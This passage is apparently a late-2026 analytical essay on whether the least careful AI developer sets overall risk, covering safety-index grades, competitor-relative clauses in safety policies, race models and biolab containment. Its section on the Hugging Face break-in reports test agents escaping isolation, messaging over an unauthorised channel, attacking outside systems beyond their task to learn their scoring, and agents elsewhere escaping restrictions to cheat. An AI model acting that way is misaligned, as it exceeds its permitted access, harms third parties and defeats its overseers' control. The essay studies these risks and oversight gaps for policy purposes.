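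SaferAI's Henry Papadatos thinks that Delangue overstates the benefit. He argues that attackers adapt faster than defenders, since a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. He concludes that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". The right-hand column of the table supports his point about hospitals. Hugging Face has expert engineers and works with AI models every day, so it can adapt much faster than a typical defender.

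Much depends on whether defenders can get the same help another way. If closed developers gave trusted defenders versions without the usual filters, those defenders could use a stronger model months before attackers had anything similar. Publishing the weights gives both sides the model on the same day. But access to a closed model can end suddenly, as it did for foreign users of Claude Fable 5 in June, so a hospital outside the United States might reasonably prefer an open-weight model that nobody can take away.

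Developers can also make open-weight tools that favour defence. Cisco released Antares, a family of models that look for vulnerabilities in code, and Mistral released Shieldstral, a small model that screens text and images against written rules. A company that runs Shieldstral alongside an open-weight model can stop its customers from misusing that model, but an attacker running the same model privately will leave Shieldstral out. Antares doesn't depend on attackers' cooperation, though finding vulnerabilities is useful to them too.

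Papadatos objects to publishing dangerous capabilities, not to open weights in general. Özcan and colleagues similarly propose that developers publish a model's weights only after rigorous testing and credible evidence that they can manage the risks. A model well below the frontier would usually pass, so defenders could still use it. Models like GLM-5.2 are harder cases because they are good enough to help Hugging Face stop an intrusion, and therefore probably good enough to help someone else attempt one.

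## How unevenly careful AI developers are, and where incidents have occurred

Whether the least careful developer sets the risk matters mainly if developers differ in how careful they are. The broadest public comparison, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), suggests that they differ a great deal. The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks, especially from AI. For the July 2026 edition, its staff gathered evidence up to 3 June on nine companies, using 37 indicators such as whether a company tests for dangerous capabilities and whether it protects whistleblowers. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, from A+ (4.3) to F (0), and the institute averaged their grades.

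| Company | Overall grade | Risk assessment | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | D- |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F |

The institute grades OpenAI's score as a C in its table but a C+ in its text. The three failing companies are American, Chinese and European, so carelessness is not limited to one region. The largest gap between neighbours in the ranking separates Google DeepMind from Meta.

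The risk assessment grade covers tests for dangerous capabilities, efforts to draw out a model's full ability, and access for outside testers. Four of the nine companies failed, mostly because they had published almost nothing for the reviewers to assess. Only five had published a safety framework, which is a policy for handling severe risks. None of the nine, including the leaders, had run trials to measure how much its flagship model helps people cause harm, and almost none had a truly independent review of its own tests.

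The differences also seem to be growing. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December, the eight companies' scores ranged from 2.67 to 0.98. By the following July, the same companies' scores ranged from 2.66 to 0.47. The top three scores had barely changed, while xAI and DeepSeek had each lost more than half a point. Changes to the index may explain some of this, since the institute had added a reviewer and two indicators, on safety incidents and military use.

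### What the grades measure

The index mostly measures what companies publish about their practices. The institute admits that it often can't tell a company that does little from one that discloses little, and that it has to assume official reports are truthful. It also sent each company a survey, and the five that answered all scored higher than the four that didn't. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but answering also helps a company's grade, partly because one indicator gives credit for it. An F is therefore good evidence that a company has given outsiders little reason to trust it, but weaker evidence about its internal practices.

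The Future of Life Institute isn't a neutral observer either. It urges several companies to restore their weakened pledges to pause development. One of its indicators is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe. A very careful company could still disagree with that statement. When the institute published the grades, David Krueger, one of the seven reviewers, called the industry's lack of progress on credible safety plans "scandalous". A less worried panel might have graded existential safety more generously, where no company scored above a D+. It would probably still have put Anthropic near the top and Mistral near the bottom, because their grades differ widely in every area.

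Some important developers have no grade. The institute chose companies mainly from a ranking of models on 11 April, but kept DeepSeek even though it had no model in the top ten. It left out Moonshot AI, whose Kimi K3.1 Pro later became the leading open-weight model, and Amazon, which makes the best American open-weight model. The institute had not published a newer edition by early December 2026, so the grades don't reflect events in the second half of the year.

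Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), a newer index, tests models instead of companies. It measures how reliably a model refuses harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. The testers run open-weight models without separate filters and use closed models through their developers' own services, to imitate a determined attacker. The results are more relevant to misuse than company ratings are, but a company whose models refuse well could still have poor security or no plan for keeping control of its agents.

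### Why the lowest grade isn't the highest risk

Mistral has the lowest grade, but whether it is the most dangerous developer also depends on what its models can do and how much people use them.

Two of the three failing companies, xAI and DeepSeek, were well behind the frontier in mid-2026. On Epoch AI's general capability index, xAI's Grok 4.3 Beta scored 148.9 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro scored 149.7. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro scored 157.9, and even its predecessor from December 2025 scored 154.7. If an attack required the abilities of GPT-5.4 Pro, better safeguards at xAI and DeepSeek would not help prevent it.

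Some kinds of misuse need far less capability, so the least careful company can matter most. The institute's reviewers gave xAI a failing grade on current harms, partly because of reports that people had used Grok to produce sexual images of children and to digitally undress people in photographs. Making such images doesn't require a frontier model, so people who want them can use whichever model has the weakest restrictions.

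A company's grade can also be a poor guide to the strength of its safeguards. Far.ai's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates what it would cost an attacker to get four leading models to help reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Testers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol at an estimated cost below $14,000, and both models resisted every attack tried. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost much less to break, and the costs for the four models differed by more than a hundredfold. Google DeepMind, graded C, therefore did badly alongside xAI, graded F. If Gemini was better than Grok at what an attacker needed, third-ranked Google DeepMind was the weak point rather than seventh-ranked xAI.

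Grades for current harms are also hard to compare because they depend partly on how many people use a company's products. Meta got a D- for current harms, below the C- of both Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, although it did at least as well as they did in every other area. One reviewer cited its record on children's safety, including a $375 million jury finding. Meta has an enormous audience, and so many more chances to harm somebody and end up in court. Similarly, lawsuits allege that chatbots from OpenAI and Google encouraged or affirmed users' self-harm. Even if every allegation is correct, the number of cases depends on how many people use the chatbots as well as on how safe they are.

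The developer with the best grade is not necessarily safe. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in November 2026 more than 1,000 people, including Nobel laureates, signed a statement about the severe risks of Anthropic's AI development. Hiscott and Hendrycks's organisation, the Center for AI Safety, led the statement, so they are hardly impartial. But Anthropic could be more careful than its rivals and still be one of the most dangerous companies, if it builds some of the most capable systems.

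### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best-documented loss-of-control incident so far happened at OpenAI, which the index ranked second. In July 2026 the company was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. It launched tens of thousands of agents, intending them to work separately and without internet access. Some got around both restrictions. About 1,200 exchanged messages through an unauthorised channel, and about 700 of these joined an attack on Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research. The researchers concluded that the agents' main aim was to find out how the test was scoring them. Some agents had recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined it anyway.

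Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems only on 19 July, and connected it to Hugging Face the next day. By OpenAI's account, the agents had obtained limited private data from Hugging Face and gained control of part of OpenAI's own research network. OpenAI (2026) called the episode an "unprecedented cyber incident" when it admitted its part on 21 July.

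Capability partly explains why this happened to one of the higher-ranked companies and not to one with an F. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a highly capable research model that the company never intended to release was mainly responsible. Its agents found and combined previously unknown security flaws, which a much weaker model probably couldn't have done. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-weight ones, to reach similar abilities soon.

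The number of agents mattered too. The 700 attackers were at most a few per cent of the agents OpenAI launched. At the same rate, a company running a hundredth as many would have had seven or fewer attackers, and they might never have found one another. Wijk and colleagues report that the agents reached milestones together that they couldn't have reached alone, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. The danger may therefore grow faster than the number of agents, since ten agents can form 45 pairs and a hundred can form 4,950. If the independent-failure rule treated each agent as a separate chance of failure, it would understate the risk from running more agents at one company.

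But OpenAI also made mistakes unrelated to size. It ran this test without protections that it had in its public products. When it later ran the model with ChatGPT's usual instructions and supporting software, the tendency to attack computer systems could fall more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also believes that the monitoring it already used on many other systems would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. In late May, one of its teams had seen agents using the message channel and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't understand what this meant.

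The index's reviewers had already pointed to a similar weakness. OpenAI had told the institute that outside testers finished their work on a model only after a period of broad internal use, and the institute recommended assessing the risks of internal use beforehand. Yet the institute also judged OpenAI the best of the nine companies at risk assessment, and the accident arose from a dangerous-capability evaluation. OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' refusals to see what they could do, as a thorough tester should. A company that never ran demanding tests couldn't have had this accident, though it might have had a worse one later, after releasing a model it didn't understand. Careful testing creates some risk of its own, so developers need to contain tests as carefully as they design them.

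Some evidence suggests that the leading companies' models are not the worst behaved. A tracker described in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) found large differences in how leading models behave as autonomous agents, with open-weight models doing worst. Agents from some lower-ranked developers may therefore be more likely to misbehave on any one task, but may have caused less trouble because they are less capable or fewer of them are running. This evidence is only suggestive, since a developer can publish a model's weights without being careless.

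### Incidents that nobody reports

Other developers may also have had similar incidents and kept quiet. When Hugging Face announced the attack, it didn't know which model was responsible (Willison, 2026). The public found out five days later because OpenAI disclosed it. Investigators might have traced the attack eventually, but if the model had come from a more secretive company, it might still be unidentified.

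Outside researchers also look mostly at companies that give them access. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). These are the four highest-ranked companies in the index. METR concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without people knowing. It also documented dozens of incidents across the major companies, and Anthropic has reported agents escaping their restrictions to cheat on tasks, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR had no such access to xAI, DeepSeek or Mistral, so a lack of known incidents there is very weak evidence that they are safe.

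Uneven disclosure can easily make a careful developer look more dangerous than a careless one. If a careful developer has 10 incidents and discloses 80% of them, while a careless one has 20 and discloses 10%, the public record will show eight incidents at the careful developer and two at the careless one. Judged by that record, the careful developer will seem four times as dangerous, even though it had half as many incidents.

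Even disclosure as full as OpenAI's leaves the company with a lot of control. OpenAI chose the dates that Wijk and colleagues could examine, which left out the later attack on its own network, and it could remove non-public information from their report. They write that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the work. They also acknowledge that trying not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators in affected some of their judgements about drafting and redaction. These compromises are reasonable when access is voluntary.

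Companies have good reason to say less about their failures. Hiscott and Hendrycks report that AI companies now face lawsuits over loss of control, and publishing a detailed account of a failure may help the people suing. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the worst, or at least review the findings. The American government had barely begun to address this by October. That month, its Super Intelligence Force held its first meeting and asked an official to set up ways of reporting incidents, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026) in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*.

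The combination of a very capable model, a huge number of agents and missing safeguards is a much more convincing explanation for OpenAI's incident than disclosure, which can explain only why people know about this incident and not others. Nobody outside the companies can yet say how much each factor contributed, because there is no comparable record from a developer with fewer agents or weaker models.

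### Which rule fits which harm

People who want to misuse AI can choose the least careful developer whose model can do what they need. Many models can produce sexual images, so one company with an F can undo the other companies' precautions. The most demanding cyberattacks may be possible only with the leading developers' models, in which case Mistral's grade doesn't affect the risk of those attacks.

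Accidents in ordinary use add up across all developers, so a widely used chatbot can cause more total harm than a more dangerous one that is used less. Suppose a popular chatbot seriously harms someone once in 10 million conversations. At 10 billion conversations a month, it causes 1,000 cases. A rival that is ten times as dangerous per conversation but has 100 million conversations a month causes 100. Making the rival perfectly safe would prevent 100 cases a month, while halving the more careful company's rate would prevent 500.

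Loss of control most closely follows the independent-failure rule, as long as one developer's failure doesn't set off another's. Using the safeguards OpenAI already had might well have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, while raising Mistral's grade to a C would not have.

The lowest grades will matter more as capability spreads. If three developers have systems that could cause a disaster, and each has a 5% chance of causing one over some period, the chance of at least one disaster is 14%. If six less careful developers then catch up, each with a 10% chance, that chance rises to 54%. If the six were as careful as the first three, it would rise to only 37%.

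## Does a careless rival justify lowering one's own protections?

A careful company with careless rivals may wonder what its own precautions achieve. If a competitor sells a model that is just as capable and easier to abuse, people whom the careful company turns away can go there instead. The argument for relaxing goes like this:

1. A rival's model is about as capable as ours and less well protected.
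2. Our own protections therefore prevent little harm.
3. They cost us speed, and so money and influence over how the industry develops.
4. We are therefore justified in lowering them, or in refusing to pause unless others do.

Lowering protections and refusing to pause are different decisions. Switching off a working filter exposes people to the danger it blocked, whereas a company that refuses to pause keeps its filters but may build something more dangerous before it has adequate protections. OpenAI has used the argument about careless rivals to reserve the right to lower its safeguards, while Anthropic now uses it mainly to explain why it won't promise to pause.

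### How the exception grew

Anthropic's original policy, from September 2023, let it loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". According to Williams and colleagues, the policy's example was a situation in which a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help with the defence. Even then, Anthropic would loosen its restrictions only after consulting government authorities.

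In October 2024 Anthropic greatly broadened the exception. It said it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent measures and in a way that seriously endangered the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own models would then add only a small amount of risk. It promised that if it did lower its safeguards, it would also acknowledge the overall danger and press the American government to regulate.

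Until version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in February 2026, Anthropic started from strong protections that it could lower if rivals didn't match them, Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It now starts from weaker ones and promises to strengthen them only if rivals do the same or it has a clear lead. It also dropped its implied promise to pause whenever it couldn't keep risks acceptable. Security good enough to stop governments from stealing its models became a recommendation for the whole industry. But Anthropic did not lower any protection it already had.

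Version 3.4, from July 2026, contains three promises about competitors. Two concern "highly capable" models, which could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost or dramatically speed up AI progress.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
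- If it has strong evidence that all competitors at this level can make such an argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.
- If a competitor has a better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

These promises leave a large gap. Suppose Anthropic has four rivals at this level, three with excellent protections and one with none. Neither promise to delay applies, because Anthropic is not in the lead and not all its competitors are careful. One of the promises would apply if the three careful companies were its only rivals, so Anthropic's policy in effect makes that commitment depend on its least careful rival.

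Anthropic can still choose to pause, as version 3.1 made explicit (Anthropic, 2026). Version 3.4 adds that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the promises don't cover. If it goes ahead with a risky model partly because rivals' models are also risky, it must publish how the risks compare and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. When that comparison plays a major role, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps to oversee the company, must both approve the decision. These checks are useful, although both bodies are part of Anthropic's own governance.

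OpenAI added its clause in April 2025, with stricter conditions than Anthropic had at the time. Before lowering its safeguards, OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a highly capable system without comparable ones, and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, stay more protective than the other developer, and share information to support that claim.

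Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that whether it adopted its protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that sentence in September but still wrote that certain protections reduce risk for society only if all relevant organisations provide similar ones. That claim is plausible for the theft of model weights, since a thief can target the least secure company that has a suitable model, but much less plausible for loss of control, where each company can reduce its own chance of causing a disaster.

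Under Meta's February 2025 framework, a model reaches the "critical" threshold only if a catastrophe would not happen without that particular model. Taken literally, this means that if two companies released equally dangerous models, neither would be critical, because the catastrophe could happen with the other one. Williams and colleagues say it's unclear how Meta applies the definition in practice.

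### What a company would have to know

To use such a clause properly, a company must show that a rival's model is dangerous enough, that the rival's protections are weaker, and that relaxing its own would add little risk. Williams and colleagues think each of these is very difficult to show. Companies struggle to judge even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it added stronger protections as a precaution because it couldn't tell whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. A company judging a rival's closed model would have to rely largely on public claims, which may be incomplete or exaggerated.

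Protections are even harder to compare. A rival may keep them secret, and a few conversations with its model won't reveal everything the company did before release. Two companies can also achieve the same protection by different methods. A company is more likely to misjudge a rival when it would save money by concluding that the rival is worse.

The more rivals a company compares itself with, the more likely it is to relax its protections by mistake. If none of five rivals is both as capable and less protected, but the company has an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding that about each, it has a 41% chance of making the mistake at least once. It could reduce this risk by asking an independent tester to confirm the comparison. This would be easiest for open-weight models, which can be tested without the developer's help, as CAISI did with Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

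### When one more careless company matters

Even if a developer is right that a rival is less careful, that doesn't show that relaxing its own protections is harmless. For misuse, relaxing them would be harmless only if attackers also knew about the rival's model, could easily switch to it and gained nothing from using both. For accidents, a chatbot that gives bad medical advice can harm its users whether or not a rival's chatbot does the same.

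Loss of control is the clearest case in which a rival's carelessness doesn't excuse a company's own risk. Williams and colleagues imagine two models that each have a 1% chance of causing it. If the models fail independently, the combined risk is 1.99%, almost double the risk from one. It could be higher if escaped models exchanged code and strategies.

Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers. They also suggest that a rival's carelessness might not excuse a company in court. If a worker had been exposed to asbestos at five mines, and exposure at any two was enough to cause cancer, each mine's owner could argue that the worker would have become ill anyway, yet some courts would hold all five owners liable. A company that had recognised a risk, protected against it and then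 stopped would be in an especially weak position, because it couldn't claim that the harm was unforeseeable.

The clauses could also lower standards across the industry. Suppose four companies protect their models to level 10 on some scale, and a fifth, equally capable company protects its own only to level 4. If each of the four has a clause like OpenAI's, which requires it to stay more protective than the careless rival, they could all drop to level 5. The industry would then lose much of its protection even though the fifth company had changed nothing.

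Standards could also fall gradually. If ten companies each add half a percentage point of risk because they think it is too little to matter, together they add about five points. Williams and colleagues call this the "boiling frog" dynamic and say that it may go unnoticed unless a regulator is watching the total. Competitor-relative clauses can therefore give the least careful developer a lot of influence over everyone else's standards, even if that developer doesn't determine the level of risk.

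### Anthropic's case for changing its policy

Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for version 3 of its policy. First, its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade others to act. Second, American politics had turned against regulation. Third, a single company might be unable to provide the strongest protections in the old policy. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND that described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

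These are good reasons to doubt that Anthropic would have kept its old promises, but they don't all support making its promises depend on what rivals do. Security that no company can provide would remain impossible even if every rival were careful. That capability is hard to measure also counts against competitor-relative clauses, since a company that can't tell whether its own model has crossed a threshold will find it even harder to tell whether a rival's has.

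Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3, offers a more practical defence. In Williams and Freund's summary, he acknowledges that moving away from the implied promise to pause is the biggest change. He stresses how much effort the existing protections against chemical and biological weapons took, and thinks sufficient regulation is unlikely. Anthropic also argues that falling behind would leave it unable to do safety research. Without a limit, this argument for keeping influence could justify almost any risk. The loss would be real, but its size depends on how useful the research is and how far behind the company would fall.

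Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but became more positive. They had never thought Anthropic was very likely to pause, and the old exception gave the company an incentive to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small, even when it wasn't. They prefer an honest statement of what the company will do to a promise it would break. They also value the new public reports, in which Anthropic has to assess the risk from its models and explain why it went ahead.

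Williams and Freund worry mainly that other companies will imitate Anthropic. Eleven had adopted frameworks after Anthropic published the first one, and some might now weaken their promises without adding similar reports. Anthropic's weaker promises could help lower standards elsewhere if its stronger ones helped raise them. Williams and Freund also point out that a company that blames a collective action problem should push harder for regulation. Amodei has since partly done so. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that his November essay calls for mandatory testing and for a way to block the training or release of models whose safety hasn't kept up with their capabilities.

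### What race models add

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety from 0 to 1. Safety slows a team down, so its speed is its capability minus its safety. The fastest team wins, and its chance of avoiding disaster equals the safety level it chose.

Suppose there are two teams and each knows how capable the other is. Winning safely is worth 1 to a team and a disaster is worth 0. If its rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between them. When e is 1, a team thinks its rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. If the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety s, the follower can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just under s − Δ. That is worth about s − Δ to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The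 follower therefore stays back as long as

s ≤ Δ / e

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.25, it can maintain 0.8, and the chance of disaster falls to 20%. The leader cuts its precautions because its rival is close and would gamble to overtake it, not because either is careless by nature. Amodei's insistence that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first" implies high enmity towards some rivals, and in this model high enmity makes the race more dangerous even if the worry behind it is reasonable.

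More teams can also make things worse, because a smaller lead leaves less room for safety. If each team's capability is drawn uniformly at random from some range, the average gap between the best two teams is a third of that range with two teams and a sixth with five.

Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that the danger rises as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is behind has a reason to take more risk, whereas a team that doesn't know its position might take that risk in a race it would have won safely. AI companies can learn a lot about each other's capabilities from public benchmarks, but much less about each other's precautions. This may be a bad combination, because they can see how close the race is but have little assurance that their rivals are being careful.

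The model has only one winner and includes only the disaster that the winner might cause, so it suits a race to superintelligence better than misuse of AI models already on sale. It also leaves no room for agreements. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) conclude that companies are more likely to cooperate on safety when they trust each other, when they all gain a lot if everyone is careful, and when they all lose a lot if everyone is careless. It also helps if a company loses little by being careful alone and gains little by exploiting a careful rival.

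Suppose two companies each get a payoff of 4 if both are careful and 1 if neither is. If only one is careful, it gets 0 and the other gets 3. Being careful is then the better choice only if a company thinks there is more than a 50% chance that the other will be careful. If an insurer or government raised the payoff from being careful alone from 0 to 0.5, a 34% chance would be enough. Trust and compensation can therefore partly replace each other, and a company can have good reason to be careful without being certain that its rivals will be. Anthropic's promise to match its competitors sets a much higher standard, since it requires strong evidence about all of them.

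### Should one company stop alone?

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which says each company and country faces "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways for everyone to slow down together.

That autumn, people argued publicly about whether a company should stop anyway. The blogger Scott Alexander opposed the strategy of "stop unilaterally, raise awareness" (SURA). In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026) describes Alexander's alternative. The more responsible companies would get as far ahead as possible, use their lead to make their AI safer, and release it just before less careful rivals catch up. Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, objects that in practice people who simply want their own side to win would follow the same plan.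 Both start from the belief that "we are the good guys" and conclude that the good guys should accelerate.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, thinks that people building something that might kill everyone need a very good reason not to stop. He also notes that Alexander still supports a global pause, so their practical disagreement is smaller than it looks and is mostly about what to do until a pause is possible.

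The most promising proposal in this argument is a conditional pause. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, suggests that a leading company could stop its frontier training, move staff to alignment and products, and resume if others don't follow. This would limit what the company loses by being the only careful one, which Askell and colleagues would expect to make cooperation easier. The company would also learn whether its rivals were willing to slow down, instead of assuming they weren't. But it would be hard to decide when the pause had failed, because a rival that privately slowed its research might look the same as one that did nothing.

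Alexander's alternative, like Anthropic's promise to delay when it is ahead, depends on having a lead to use up. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expects Anthropic to end up with a lead of less than a month. Anthropic's promise lasts only while it believes it has a significant lead, so it could then stop delaying almost as soon as it had started.

### The six-week delay

Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks shows that a company can slow part of its work without waiting for its rivals. The delay was meant to improve the next model's alignment and make its weights harder to steal. Amodei announced it 11 days after the company's shares began trading and, as quoted by StanislavKrym, called it "very substantial" in such a close race. He gave no sign that the promises about competitors had required the delay.

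Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, reports that the median delay to dangerous capabilities in the group's model is only two or three days, about 5% to 7% of the six weeks, although he thinks this is slightly too low. He attributes the small delay to Anthropic continuing its research and development, rather than to careless rivals. If researchers keep finding better methods while a training run waits, the later run can make up much of the lost time. With a two-month lead, Anthropic could hold back the frontier by six weeks only if its whole schedule moved by six weeks.

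The estimate also measures only time, not how much safer the next model will be or how much harder it will be to steal. A delay that postponed dangerous capabilities by only a day could still be worthwhile if it prevented a theft. The phrase "not stopping R&D" also leaves out part of what Anthropic did. Roger Dearnaley, replying to StanislavKrym, points out that the company has moved a significant number of researchers from improving capabilities to alignment and safety, which might slow it down more than the pause in training.

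In the group's model, a rule that restricts research itself has much larger effects. Anthropic has said it will experiment with waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop the next. Lifland estimates that continuing this practice as AI research became automated would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks, and automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same model to study the longer wait that Amodei recommends for the industry. Even that would postpone superintelligence by only about four months, because researchers would continue working with a slightly older AI model. Amodei had hoped that slowing down might gain a year or two.

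So the November delay is a poor test of whether the least careful developer sets the pace. A better test would be for a leader to stop all capability research while its rivals continued. Even then, the rivals might slow down without meaning to. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that a US slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal.

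If a leader's delay also slows its rival, the leader could hold back the frontier by more than its own lead. When a leader with a lead of L months delays by D months and a fraction f of that delay passes on to the rival, the leader can hold back the frontier by up to L + fD months instead of L. For example, with a two-month lead and a six-month delay, half of which passes on, the maximum is five months instead of two. The fraction is probably larger for a rival that depends on copying the leader than for one that does its own frontier research, so a leader could slow a distant imitator more easily than a close competitor.

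## The uneven safety record of high-containment laboratories

Most of the well-documented serious laboratory accidents with dangerous pathogens happened in places that now get close to full marks for their biosafety laws. If the least careful institution determines how much risk everyone faces, most serious accidents should have happened in countries with the weakest biosafety. The high-scoring places may have more accidents on record because they do more of the dangerous work, or because accidents elsewhere never became public.

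### What levels 3 and 4 mean

Each biosafety level sets out the precautions a laboratory should take to protect its staff and keep pathogens in. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* (Garbuglia, Zulian and colleagues, 2026) summarises the World Health Organization's requirements for level 3. The laboratory has to be physically separate from laboratories doing other work, and people enter through double doors with an airlock. Air pressure is lower inside than outside, so air flows in through any gap, and fine filters clean the air before it leaves.

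Level 4 is for contagious and lethal pathogens with few or no effective treatments, such as the viruses that cause Ebola, Lassa fever and smallpox. In most level-4 laboratories, staff wear full-body suits with their own air supply, while in a few they handle everything inside sealed cabinets instead (King's College London, *Global BioLabs Report 2023*, 2023). About three-quarters of level-4 laboratories are in built-up areas, where an escaped pathogen could quickly reach many people.

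Some laboratories call themselves "level 3 plus" because they take extra precautions for riskier work, such as experiments that make a virus spread more easily. King's College London found 57 of them. There is no international guidance on what the extra precautions should be, and little or no research on whether they are good enough.

Nobody has a complete list of high-containment laboratories. At the beginning of 2023, King's College London counted 69 at level 4 in 27 countries, of which 51 were operating, three were under construction and 15 were planned. Garbuglia and colleagues cite a mapping study by Muluneh and colleagues that found 110 at level 4 in 34 countries and 3,515 at level 3 in 149 countries. They also cite a World Health Organization figure of 43 at level 4. The counts probably differ partly because countries define maximum containment differently.

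Level-3 laboratories are even harder to count. No comprehensive list existed, so Georgetown University researchers used scientific publications to find them for CSET's *Mapping Biosafety Level 3 Laboratories by Publications*. Williams, Lewis and colleagues put the number at 460 or more in *Biosafety and Biosecurity*, a World Bank chapter on preventing pandemics. The true number must be much higher, because the United States alone had 1,362 in 2008, according to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*. In Muluneh and colleagues' count, 47% of the world's level-3 laboratories are American.

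### Scores for written rules

King's College London also scored the laws of the 27 countries that had or planned a level-4 laboratory. The scores cover biosafety (accidental release), biosecurity (theft and deliberate misuse) and dual-use research (legitimate research whose results somebody could use to cause harm). The table gives the scores for eleven of these countries.

| Place | Biosafety (out of 20) | Biosecurity (out of 18) | Dual-use research (out of 10) |
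|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 20 | 17 | 3 |
| Canada | 20 | 17 | 9 |
| United States | 19 | 18 | 5 |
| United Kingdom | 18 | 17 | 5 |
| China | 18 | 15 | 0 |
| Taiwan | 18 | 14 | 3 |
| Singapore | 18 | 13 | 0 |
| Russia | 15 | 12 | 0 |
| India | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Gabon | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Saudi Arabia | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Of the 27 countries, 21 are in the top band for biosafety laws, 12 for biosecurity laws, and only one, Canada, for laws on dual-use research. A country can therefore have thorough rules for preventing accidents but none about which experiments are too dangerous to do.

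These scores measure written rules, not practice. Koblentz (2023), one of the project's directors, warns in testimony to the US Congress, *Biosafety and Risky Research*, that they "cannot and should not" be read as measuring how rigorously a country applies its laws or whether its laboratories obey them. Countries also get no points for voluntary guidelines, so one with excellent guidelines but few laws would score badly. India's 5 points, for example, include none of the 12 available for requirements on laboratories, such as training staff and reporting incidents.

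The points are also a crude measure of importance. The United States lost its one point because it has no national body to oversee biosafety. It would have lost the same amount for having no rules on protective clothing, though the lack of a regulator seems much more serious.

Care probably varies even more among the countries that King's College London didn't score. According to Garbuglia and colleagues, 34 African countries report having at least one level-3 laboratory, and 32 of them lack biosafety regulations, legislation or mandatory training. Williams, Lewis and colleagues put average biosafety and biosecurity capacity at 70 out of 100 in high-income countries and 32 in low-income ones. They add that poorer countries may not have the wrong priorities, since those countries currently do relatively little of this research.

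### What a weakest-link rule predicts

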